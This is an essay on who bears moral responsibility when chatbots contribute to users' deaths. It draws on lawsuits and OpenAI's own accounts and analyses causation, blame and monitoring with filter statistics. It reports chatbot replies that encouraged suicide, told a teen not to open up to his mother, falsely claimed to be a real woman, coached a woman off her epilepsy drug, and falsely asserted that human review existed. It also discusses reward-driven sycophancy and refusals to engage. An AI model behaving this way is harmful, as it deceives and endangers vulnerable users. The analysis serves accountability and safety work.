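# Who is morally responsible when a chatbot contributes to a user's death

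## Which deaths are at issue, and what does it mean to be responsible for one?

Since 2023, a number of people have died after long exchanges with chatbots. Most died by suicide. Others died in an accident, from an overdose or after stopping a medicine. Relatives often discovered the conversations only afterwards, and several families have sued the company that made the chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces most of these lawsuits.

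A court can settle who must pay, but whether anybody is morally responsible is a separate question, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on every word the chatbot produced. The people involved include the engineers who trained the model, the managers who decided when to release it, the investors who funded it, and the user who kept typing. Lawsuits still help with the moral question because they have made private chat records and claims about company decisions public. But a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives one side's story before any court has tested it, so a claim that rests on a complaint alone is an allegation.

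A large language model is a program that a company has trained on an enormous amount of writing so that it can continue a text plausibly, word by word. Fine-tuning is further training that shapes how the model answers, including how warm it sounds, what it refuses and how readily it agrees. A chatbot product is the model plus everything a company puts around it, such as an app, hidden written instructions about its tone or the character it should play, a memory of earlier conversations, and filters for dangerous messages. The company that offers the product to the public is its deployer, and it may have got the model from someone else. A safeguard is any training choice, rule, filter or staff procedure meant to prevent a harmful reply or respond to danger. Nobody at the company writes or approves the individual replies. The model generates each one with some randomness, so the same message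 can get answers that range from good to terrible.

### Five deaths

In March 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of correspondence with "Eliza", a chatbot on an app called Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. Public knowledge of the exchange comes from his widow, who shared the chat logs with journalists, and from the extracts they printed. The replies reportedly encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in return for an AI saving the planet, and included a promise that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. One reply was a question about why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was working on the model's safety.

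Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a service that offers conversation with fictional characters, to talk to a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Those facts are on record, but the rest of this account comes from a lawsuit that became public in October 2024. In it, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became intensely attached to the character and increasingly isolated. She also alleges that in his last conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot replied by urging him to come home to the character as soon as possible. Out of context the reply reads as romantic, but Garcia's case depends on what it meant to a boy who had been writing about killing himself.

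Adam Raine was 16 and lived in California. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, confided suicidal thoughts to it from November, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, helped him write a suicide note and advised him against telling his parents about an earlier attempt. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that they also allege it cut him off from the people who loved him. They partly blame the humanlike manner of GPT-4o, the model he used, and its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100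 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because seven months of conversations could include both those referrals and the replies that the parents quote.

Thongbue Wongbandue had no wish to die when he set out in March 2025 to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona from Meta, which owns Facebook. He was 76, had suffered episodes of confusion since early 2025, and had been exchanging romantic messages with the chatbot. According to press accounts of the chats, it told him repeatedly that it was a real woman and invited him to a street address in New York. His family tried to talk him out of the trip but failed. While hurrying for a train in New Brunswick, New Jersey, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died after three days on life support.

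The most recent of the five deaths involves a prescription drug. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle with epilepsy, had taken lamotrigine for several years to prevent seizures. She averaged more than 1,500 ChatGPT messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). She then learned that she was losing her job. She was having trouble with memory and speech, feared that this would keep her from finding another job, and asked ChatGPT to help her lower her dose. She died on 12 February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

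Wan's parents sued in October 2026. They allege that she worked out a schedule with ChatGPT that took her from her regular dose to nothing in roughly 25 days, and that no doctor had recommended it, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026). They also say that ChatGPT explained her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery, and once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. The logs support part of this account. The New York Times, whose findings WPXI relayed, counted at least 158 times that Wan raised worries about the taper. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to doctors and trust them, but most of its replies did not.

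No court has yet tested her parents' central claim, that stopping the drug contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). The examiner's finding does not settle it. Doctors use the term when a person with epilepsy dies and they can find no other explanation. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk, but some people who take their medicine faithfully also die this way.

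These deaths differ enough that an argument about responsibility that fits one may not fit another. The Belgian case is mainly about encouragement, and Setzer's is about attachment. The Raines' main complaint is about the information the chatbot gave their son and its advice to keep quiet. Wongbandue travelled because a chatbot told him something false. Wan, if her parents are right, died because of bad medical advice. A filter that detects talk of suicide might have made a difference to the Belgian man, Setzer or Raine, but not to Wongbandue or Wan, who wanted to live. Reliable age checks could have protected only the two boys, Setzer and Raine. These categories also overlap. The Raines allege attachment as well, and someone who sends 1,500 messages a week is using a chatbot for more than occasional medical questions.

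### Six ways of being responsible

Arguments about these deaths often go wrong because people use "responsible" to mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses, adapting a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A person can be a cause of something, have a role that carries duties, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of moral responsibility. An outcome can be attributable to a person, so that others may fairly ask for that person's reasons, or the person can deserve blame for it. For chatbot deaths, it also helps to distinguish blame from owing the bereaved an account and from having a duty to prevent the next death.

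In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents are suing three OpenAI companies, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and ten employees and ten investors identified by the placeholder name John Doe. Whether Altman is responsible for Adam's death depends on which sense of "responsible" is meant.

Porter and colleagues adopt a broad test for causation. Something is a cause if it was a necessary member of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, even if it was not the only cause or the biggest. Calling someone a cause in this sense does not accuse them of wrongdoing. If ChatGPT's replies contributed to Adam's death, then the release of GPT-4o was among the causes, and so, very likely, were the man who ran the company that released it, the engineers, the investors, and perhaps the maker of Adam's phone.

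Altman also clearly has responsibilities that come with his role. Anyone who runs a company with hundreds of millions of users has duties towards them, and these duties existed before Adam opened the app and would exist if he had lived. Porter and colleagues add that a role can itself be unfair. Its holder must know what it demands and be able to carry it out, and it must not conflict with the holder's other duties. For example, nobody should have to deliver a product by a date that rules out making it acceptably safe. An engineer might offer such a deadline as an excuse, but the excuse is weaker for a chief executive, who has a large say in setting deadlines.

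Roles are also central to the Wan lawsuit. Her parents argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A doctor who takes a patient off an epilepsy drug has a duty to monitor her afterwards. On Porter and colleagues' view, a program cannot have that duty, even though it can do the doctor's task of drawing up a schedule. Either people at the company have the duty, or the patient was treated without anybody owing her the care that normally comes with treatment.

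A person is blameworthy for an outcome if they deserve blame for it because they acted wrongly, with enough control and knowledge. Neither the public evidence nor Altman's job title settles whether he is blameworthy. The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to release in 2024 at the expense of users' safety, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. If that is true, and Altman made the decision knowing the danger, the case for blaming him is strong. The case is much weaker if nobody could have foreseen the danger, or if others kept the warnings from him.

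Answerability, by contrast, does not require a finding of fault. To be answerable is to owe the people harmed an account of what one did and why. When a patient dies unexpectedly in hospital, the family may ask what happened before anyone knows whether a doctor made a mistake, and "we did everything right, and here is the record" can be a complete answer. The Raines can likewise ask Altman why the conversations went on and who, if anyone, saw the warning signs. He owes them a reply even if the truthful one clears everybody at OpenAI. This notion is wider than that of Porter and colleagues, who tie the demand for reasons to authorship, and so to control and foresight. It still asks more of a company than publishing its regrets, because the bereaved can check an account against the records and find it false or evasive, which they cannot do with an expression of sorrow.

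Courts decide who is liable, meaning who must pay compensation or bear a penalty, and that can differ from who is to blame. The first two claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* are for strict product liability, one over the product's design and one over a failure to warn. The next two are for negligence, on the same two grounds. To win on negligence, the parents must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company can have to pay however careful its staff were, if the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. A jury could therefore make OpenAI pay without finding that Altman or anyone else behaved badly. It is also possible that people did behave badly and the law gives the family no remedy.

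All of that is what philosophers call backward-looking responsibility, because it concerns a death that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something happens, or does not happen, in the future. Altman has this duty for as long as he runs the company, even if he turns out not to be at all to blame for Adam's death. The Raines' demands concern this kind of responsibility. According to the Los Angeles Times, they want OpenAI to verify ages, give parents control over their children's use and automatically end conversations that turn to methods of self-harm. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the newspaper that the family wants this never to happen to anybody again.

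The answers would be different for a hypothetical OpenAI engineer who helped to fine-tune GPT-4o, raised doubts about how readily it agreed with users, lost the argument and left the company in 2024. She may be as much a cause of the death as Altman is. She had a role and believed she had fulfilled it. She probably deserves no blame, though one might ask whether she should have gone to the press. She could tell the Raines things they badly want to know. She can no longer change ChatGPT, so she cannot have the duty to repair it.

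### When is blame fair?

Blame has the most demanding conditions of the six senses. Philosophers usually require moral agency, a causal contribution, control, knowledge and wrongdoing, and Porter and colleagues use a similar list. Each condition is necessary and none is enough alone, so identifying the person whose job it was to prevent a harm does not by itself show that they are to blame for it.

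Moral agency is the capacity to act, or refrain from acting, for reasons. Adult humans normally have it. On the dominant view, ChatGPT does not, so nobody can properly blame it for what it told Wan about her seizures. Some philosophers base this view on AI's lack of consciousness or sentience, and others on its lack of understanding. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose to do otherwise than it does. If they are right, a company cannot transfer its moral duties to its model, even when it delegates tasks to it. The prevailing view does count institutions as moral agents, but Porter and colleagues accept this only in a weak form, in which a company's agency ultimately reduces to that of the people in it.

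The causal condition excludes people who had nothing to do with the death. A Meta engineer who worked only on virtual-reality headsets is not to blame for Wongbandue's fall, even if she was careless in that work.

The control condition requires that a person could have influenced the outcome. A clerk who answered billing queries at Character.AI could not have affected the replies that Setzer received. Control also comes in degrees. No one controls exactly what a language model will write in a single reply, so no one could have picked out the sentence about coming home and deleted it in advance. But people at the company could make such replies more or less likely, because they could decide whether a 14-year-old should be able to conduct a romance with the product at all, and what should happen once a user wrote about suicide.

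A person meets the knowledge condition if they knew, or should have known, that the harm might follow. Chai's staff could say in early 2023 that they had never heard of such a death. OpenAI's staff could not say so in the spring of 2025, when the Setzer lawsuit had been public for months. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, about 1.2 million people, write about suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped, but a company that has published it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. Still, the company must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred. Knowing that some users are suicidal gives it little reason to foresee harm to a woman with epilepsy who wants to think more clearly. The relevant knowledge in her case is that people ask chatbots about their medicines and act on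 the answers, which is not hard to foresee either.

Wrongdoing means falling short of a duty, or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another. It is a separate condition because someone can knowingly and freely contribute to a death without doing anything wrong. If lamotrigine slowed Wan's thinking, whoever prescribed it contributed to her death. The prescriber chose freely and presumably knew that such drugs can have this effect, but is not to blame, because prescribing a standard medicine to a patient who needs it is good practice.

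These conditions are easy to apply to one person acting alone. If a friend had written those replies to Adam Raine over seven months, few people would doubt that the friend was to blame. Inside a company, different people can meet different conditions without anyone meeting all of them. A researcher might read worrying test results but have no power over the release, while the manager who has that power never sees the results, or sees a summary with the worrying parts removed. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where many people together produce a harm and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. How hard it is in the case of a chatbot depends on who decided what.

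## Who shapes what a chatbot says to a person in danger?

On 27 March 2025, two weeks before he died, Adam Raine told ChatGPT about a difficult conversation with his mother. The *First Amended Complaint*, which his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, quotes part of the reply, which said that for now it was "okay—and honestly wise—to avoid opening up" to her about his pain. Nobody at OpenAI wrote that sentence, and the lawyers name nobody who read it while Adam was alive. But it resulted from many people's decisions. Some of those people could have known where their decisions might lead, and some can still change them.

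### The people behind the sentence

The first people to shape what a chatbot says are those who wrote the text it learned its phrasing from, and they had probably never heard of OpenAI. That text presumably includes forum posts by teenagers whose parents let them down and advice columns that recommend waiting for a better moment to talk. Each writer controlled only what they wrote. They could not have known that a trace of their words would reach a boy in crisis, and they cannot take it back. The people who collected the text had more control. They chose which sites to copy and what to filter out, and they could find out, at least roughly, whether the collection included forums where people encourage one another to die. Once the model is in use, they can do little to change it, because removing a source means training again from the start, so in practice their changes affect the next model.

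Fine-tuning teams have far more control over how a chatbot responds to a sad teenager. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's rules, and whether users like it. Engineers decide which signals to include and how much each one counts.

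Companies commonly pay raters to write model answers or to pick the better of two replies. A rater sees only a short exchange and follows instructions written by someone else. She may prefer the warmer of two replies to an unhappy boy, and for that one exchange she may be right. She cannot see that thousands of such preferences might produce a model that takes the boy's side against his mother. The engineers who set the weights can test for that and can still act after release. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. After the company retrained its default model in 2025, the share of replies that followed its rules on suicide rose from 77 to 91 per cent in its tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

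Other staff write the rules that training is supposed to instil. OpenAI has published its rules since 2024 in a document called the Model Spec. Its writers can ask clinicians how to reply well to a suicidal person, and they can revise the text whenever they want. But they can't make the model comply, because a rule has no effect until somebody trains the model on it or adds it to the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation.

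Product managers decide which features and default settings surround the model. At OpenAI, somebody chose to let ChatGPT remember details from earlier conversations and to switch this memory on by default. Adam left it on. His parents' lawyers allege that the memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". If so, the stored facts that made ChatGPT sound like an old friend could also have triggered stricter rules for a minor. The lawyers also allege that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT. Product managers can see such usage figures, but a team that counts long sessions as success will interpret his as a sign of satisfaction. Product decisions are also among the easiest to reverse, because a company can change a default setting for everybody at once.

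Monitoring staff decide what happens when software detects a dangerous message. They are the only people at the company who could have learned about Adam in particular, rather than users in general, while there was still time to help him. Whether they can learn about one user depends on what the software passes on to them and how many of them there are. Executives influence this because they set budgets and launch dates, and they can also withdraw a model. What executives know depends on what they ask and what their staff tell them. The Raines' lawyers allege that some investors pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o early.

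In Adam's case, one company both trained the model and offered it to the public, but often two companies are involved. A small firm that sells an AI companion may rent a model from a large developer, write a character for it and never see the training data. As the deployer, the firm decides who may use the product and what happens when a user mentions suicide. It probably knows more about its users than the developer does, but less about the model. A developer that rents out its model can still update it or cut off a careless deployer. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can do neither, and only the deployer can change what users get.

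Finally, the user writes half of the conversation. Adam knew more about his own state than anyone at OpenAI. But he probably did not know how OpenAI trained the model, or that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which the company acknowledged in a post four months after his death.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The most detailed public account of these people's work comes from OpenAI and describes a mistake. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

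The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases. The new signal also gave users a part in shaping ChatGPT, since a woman who clicked thumbs-up because it took her side in a family quarrel was helping to train the replies that strangers would get.

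Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update in several ways. Automated evaluations of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Because people like flattery, a flattering model can do well on such a test. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although staff also tested replies to questions about suicide and health. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process.

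Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to catching the problem. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style, but some reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The company had to weigh a few testers' unease against good metrics. It launched the model, citing the positive signals from users, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

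In its account of the launch, OpenAI writes "we decided", but it doesn't name the person or committee that approved the launch or say whether anybody argued for delay. The account is unusually candid as an explanation of a technical failure, and it goes some way towards answerability because it gives reasons that outsiders can examine. It is much less useful for judging whether any individual was to blame, which would depend on what the approver knew about the testers' doubts and whether he or she could have waited another week.

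The account also shows how much control a company keeps after release, since OpenAI's staff could change the replies of the entire service within a day or two of deciding to. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed its hidden instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

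Adam died thirteen days before the rollout began, so this update cannot have affected anything he read. His parents' lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had skewed towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" as though it covered the model he had used. The quotation comes from *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), where the company was explaining what this one update had done.

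OpenAI wrote that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so people at the company knew of the danger before the update, although OpenAI did not say for how long. The version it restored as more balanced was the one in use before 24 April, probably the same one that Adam had used in his last days. OpenAI also wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. Such use may have been less common then, but OpenAI had foreseen conversations about mental health, since its rules of May 2024 already contained instructions for them.

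### What the Raines allege about OpenAI's decisions

The amended complaint mainly claims that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm, cut short its safety tests, and ignored what its own software had detected. OpenAI filed its first answer in November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* noted that the court had not yet put the answer on its website, so the early public accounts came from reporters who had seen it.

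OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for several kinds of inappropriate content, including anything that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The Raines' lawyers read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording is narrower. It would cover a request for a story that glamorises self-harm, but a boy who writes that life seems meaningless is not asking for such content.

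The first Model Spec replaced the guidelines on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched. When a user raised mental health, ChatGPT was now to give them space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". The revision of 12 February 2025 kept the instruction to stay in the conversation. It left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on risky situations, which instructed the model to try to prevent imminent harm. In a short summary of *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family's lawyers say this downgraded the ban on encouraging self-harm. Yet in the complaint they acknowledge that the revised rules still included the words "must not encourage or enable self-harm". They wrote in October 2025 that the rules in force when Adam died were still in place.

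Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told Time that a rule to keep the conversation going contradicts a rule not to enable self-harm. The two rules are logically compatible, and helpline volunteers follow both every night. There is also a reason to keep talking, since a person who finally confides in someone and gets a flat refusal may conclude that nobody wants to hear. But volunteers have training, a supervisor and an end to their shift, and it was much less certain that a language model could follow both rules over months of conversation with the same boy. In September 2025 a group of clinicians publicly recommended a middle course, in which ChatGPT would answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and by directing them to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

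The reply of 27 March broke the rules then in force, which required the model to encourage people to seek support. Instead, it praised a boy for not seeking it. The rule writers can fairly say that they never asked for that sentence, but they have a weaker defence for the length of the conversation, because they had instructed the model never to end one. Reports of OpenAI's answer mention no specific response to the allegation about the rules, and Edelson complained that the company had ignored it.

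According to the complaint, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and he moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. He allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and cut months of planned evaluation to one week. The lawyers rely partly on press reports and on statements by employees, one of whom said that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same charge against Altman in similar words, but it is not independent confirmation, and both complaints cite the remark about the party.

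*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported that OpenAI defended the launch in a court filing, stating that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing. That could be true even if the Raines are right that the launch was rushed. The team that described its work as "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, which at OpenAI include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Another month of those tests would probably not have turned up a reply about avoiding one's mother. OpenAI also retrained GPT-4o several times between its launch and Adam's death, so it had more chances to find the problem after launch week.

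A more troubling allegation is that OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single prompts, where a tester asks one harmful question, records the answer and moves on. The lawyers infer this from a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when tested that way, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI tested it in conversations of several turns. Test conversations are not a sample of ordinary use, so the lower score doesn't mean that a quarter of real conversations went wrong. But the two scores show that a model can do perfectly on one kind of test and badly on another that is closer to the way Adam used it.

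OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued, that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A chatbot might give a crisis number at the first mention of suicide but, after many messages, produce an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company wrote that it had learned this "over time", which leaves open whether its staff knew before April 2025, the question that matters most for the knowledge condition.

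OpenAI runs software that scores messages for content such as violence or self-harm. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with a confidence above 50 per cent and 23 above 90. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The family's lawyers point out that ChatGPT would refuse to print the text of a copyrighted book, so the company could block replies when it wanted to.

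The same figures show that the last image Adam uploaded, which should have caused alarm, got a self-harm score of zero. A system that relied on that score alone would have missed the danger on the final night, although it had plenty of evidence from the previous months. In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that its software sometimes underestimates how serious a message is, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

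The complaint describes what OpenAI's systems "tracked" but doesn't identify any employee who saw the flags. If nobody saw them, it is hard to blame a particular moderator for ignoring Adam. The question is then whether to blame whoever decided that several hundred flags on one account didn't need a person's attention, even if they decided this only by never setting up a procedure.

The accounts of OpenAI's answer give no specific response about the flags. OpenAI's general defence is that Adam misused the product. Its terms require under-18s to have a parent's consent, and they prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to get round its safeguards. OpenAI says Adam did get round them. His parents agree that he sometimes claimed to be writing about a fictional character, but they allege that one of ChatGPT's replies had suggested that explanation. The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm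 is an odd defence against the allegation about the flags, because OpenAI's own software had been flagging Adam's messages about self-harm for months.

The full logs could resolve part of the dispute by showing how the referrals to help and the harmful replies followed one another, though they can't show what Altman was told in May 2024. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively, and said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

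### How many people are in danger, and could anyone watch over them?

OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15 per cent of users comes from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The figure covers people whose messages show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. It therefore leaves out anyone who hides their intentions and includes people who will never act on them. That month, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of users had an attachment to ChatGPT that seemed to be harming their lives, and that 0.07 per cent showed signs of psychosis or mania. The Raines' lawyers quote Altman's estimate, from September 2025, that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died.

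Suppose that a company wanted to find everyone in danger. OpenAI gave its weekly users as 1.2 billion in September 2026. If 0.15 per cent of them are in danger, that is 1.8 million people. Now assume a filter that catches 90 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. These are invented values, and they would make a good filter. It would find 1.62 million people in danger and miss 180,000. It would also flag 1 per cent of the other 1,198.2 million users, or just under 12 million people who are in no danger. The total comes to about 13.6 million flagged users a week, and the share of them who are really in danger is

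1.62 million ÷ (1.62 million + 11.98 million) ≈ 12 per cent.

So about seven of every eight alarms are false. The filter is wrong about only 1 per cent of safe users, but they far outnumber those in danger. This imbalance also makes a claim of high accuracy almost worthless here. According to the Raines' lawyers, OpenAI's documentation states that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. If 0.15 per cent of users are in danger, a filter that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.85 per cent of users.

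A company can adjust the filter or build a better one, and the results change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumed filter | Users flagged per week | Share of them in danger | People in danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 61.7 million | 3% | 18,000 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 13.6 million | 12% | 180,000 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.8 million | 57% | 180,000 |
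| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.5 million | 51% | 540,000 |

If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 13.6 million users every week, the company would need about 28,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week. Five minutes is not long to judge whether a stranger is about to die. Some 12 million of the users would be safe, including nurses, novelists and people grieving for a relative, and staff would be reading their intensely private conversations without helping them. If reviewers could also call the police, a false alarm might send officers to someone's door. Some of the people who most need to talk might stop if they knew that a stranger could be reading.

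This is a strong argument against sending every flag to a human reviewer, but a much weaker one for never sending any, because flags on the same account add up. If the filter's mistakes were independent from week to week, the chance of it wrongly flagging the same safe user four weeks running would be one in 100 million, or about a dozen people worldwide. The true number would be far higher, because some safe users, such as crime writers, will set off the filter every week. But several hundred flags on a 16-year-old's account, rising month after month, are a different kind of evidence from one alarming message, and a company could reserve its reviewers for such patterns. OpenAI has since introduced "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that only becomes clear over time.

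Most responses to a flag don't need a human reader. In September 2025 OpenAI began using a model that follows safety guidelines more consistently for some conversations that showed acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). This is reasonable even when seven flags in eight are wrong, because a novelist flagged by mistake loses very little by getting a more careful answer than she needed. Contacting a parent or the emergency services requires much stronger evidence.

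Human review can also go wrong. A woman suing OpenAI fears that another user will kill her. She alleges that the company's safety systems shut down his account and that employees then restored it.

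## How can anyone tell whether a chatbot contributed to a death?

People at a chatbot company can be to blame for a user's death only if the chatbot contributed to it. Adam Raine's parents believe that their son would be alive if he had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI answers that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he started using it. Nobody can observe how his last seven months would have gone without ChatGPT, so the evidence has to come from his chat logs and from what happens to other users.

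### What would have happened otherwise?

The usual test of causation asks whether a death would have happened but for some earlier event. A chatbot invited Thongbue Wongbandue to New York, and he fell while hurrying to catch a train. He would almost certainly not have been there without the invitation, so it was a cause of his fall. In Bowen Wan's case, we have to judge both whether she would have stopped taking her epilepsy drug without ChatGPT and whether she would have lived if she had kept taking it. It is much harder to judge what Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and the Belgian man, who were all in great distress, would have done after a different conversation.

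The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so by the but-for test her throw did not break the bottle. The same problem arises when a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, so by this test no voter helped to elect him.

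A company could use this reasoning to excuse almost anything. If a chatbot gave a man dangerous information that he had also read on a website, its maker could say that he would have died anyway. The website's owner could say the same, and then nobody would have caused his death. Chockler and Halpern instead ask whether the outcome would have depended on an event if some other facts had been different. If Billy had not thrown his rock, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw hers, so her throw is a cause. A further condition in their definition excludes Billy's throw because his rock never hit the bottle.

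A conversation with a chatbot can contribute to someone's death even if he was already lonely, ill and out of work. Without the conversation, the death might have happened later, or not at all if the crisis had passed.

The families complain about omissions as much as actions. No one phoned Adam's parents, and no filter ended the conversation. Omissions can pass the but-for test, but far too many do. When a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard looks at his phone, everyone else on the beach also failed to rescue her, but people call the lifeguard's inaction the cause because rescuing swimmers was his job. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the definition of causation to take account of what is normal, because people's causal judgements depend on it. So a dispute about whether OpenAI's inaction caused a death may really be about what OpenAI ought to have done.

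Judging an omission also requires saying what should have happened instead. If ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis resources as often as OpenAI says, one more referral might not have changed anything, but a call to his parents might have made a big difference. Refusing to talk about suicide isn't safe either. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) found that language models' risky replies to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts came mainly from overlooking the disclosure, but also from refusing to engage. Suppressing the refusals made the models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. A protocol based on clinicians' guidance consistently reduced both the risk and the refusals.

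A false statement can make an omission worse. *AI and Suicide*, a blog essay by Gyges on reported cases, describes the death of Joshua Enneking, who was 26. ChatGPT had told him that a human review system existed, and on his last day he seems to have tried to trigger it so that somebody would come and stop him. According to Gyges, there was no such system, and nobody came. If this account is right, ChatGPT's reply may have done more harm than silence, because someone who thinks help is coming has less reason to call anyone else.

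### Putting a number on dependence

Chockler and Halpern turn their definition into a score. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event in question. The event's score is then

1 ÷ (1 + k),

and an event that is not a cause at all scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of his six voters would score 1.

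Suppose a company has an age check, a filter that ends dangerous conversations, and a team that reviews heavily flagged accounts. All three fail and a boy dies, although any one of them would have saved him. If the filter had worked, nothing else would have had to change for him to live, so k is 0 and the filter's failure scores 1. The other two failures also score 1, for the same reason. The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole, and the manager in charge of the age check cannot say that she is responsible for only a third of the death.

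Suppose a man reads the same dangerous information in a chatbot's reply and on a website, and either alone would have been enough to lead to his death. His death would depend on the reply only if the website were removed. That is one change, so k is 1 and the reply and the website each score 1/2. If he had read the information on ten websites instead of one, the reply would score 1/11.

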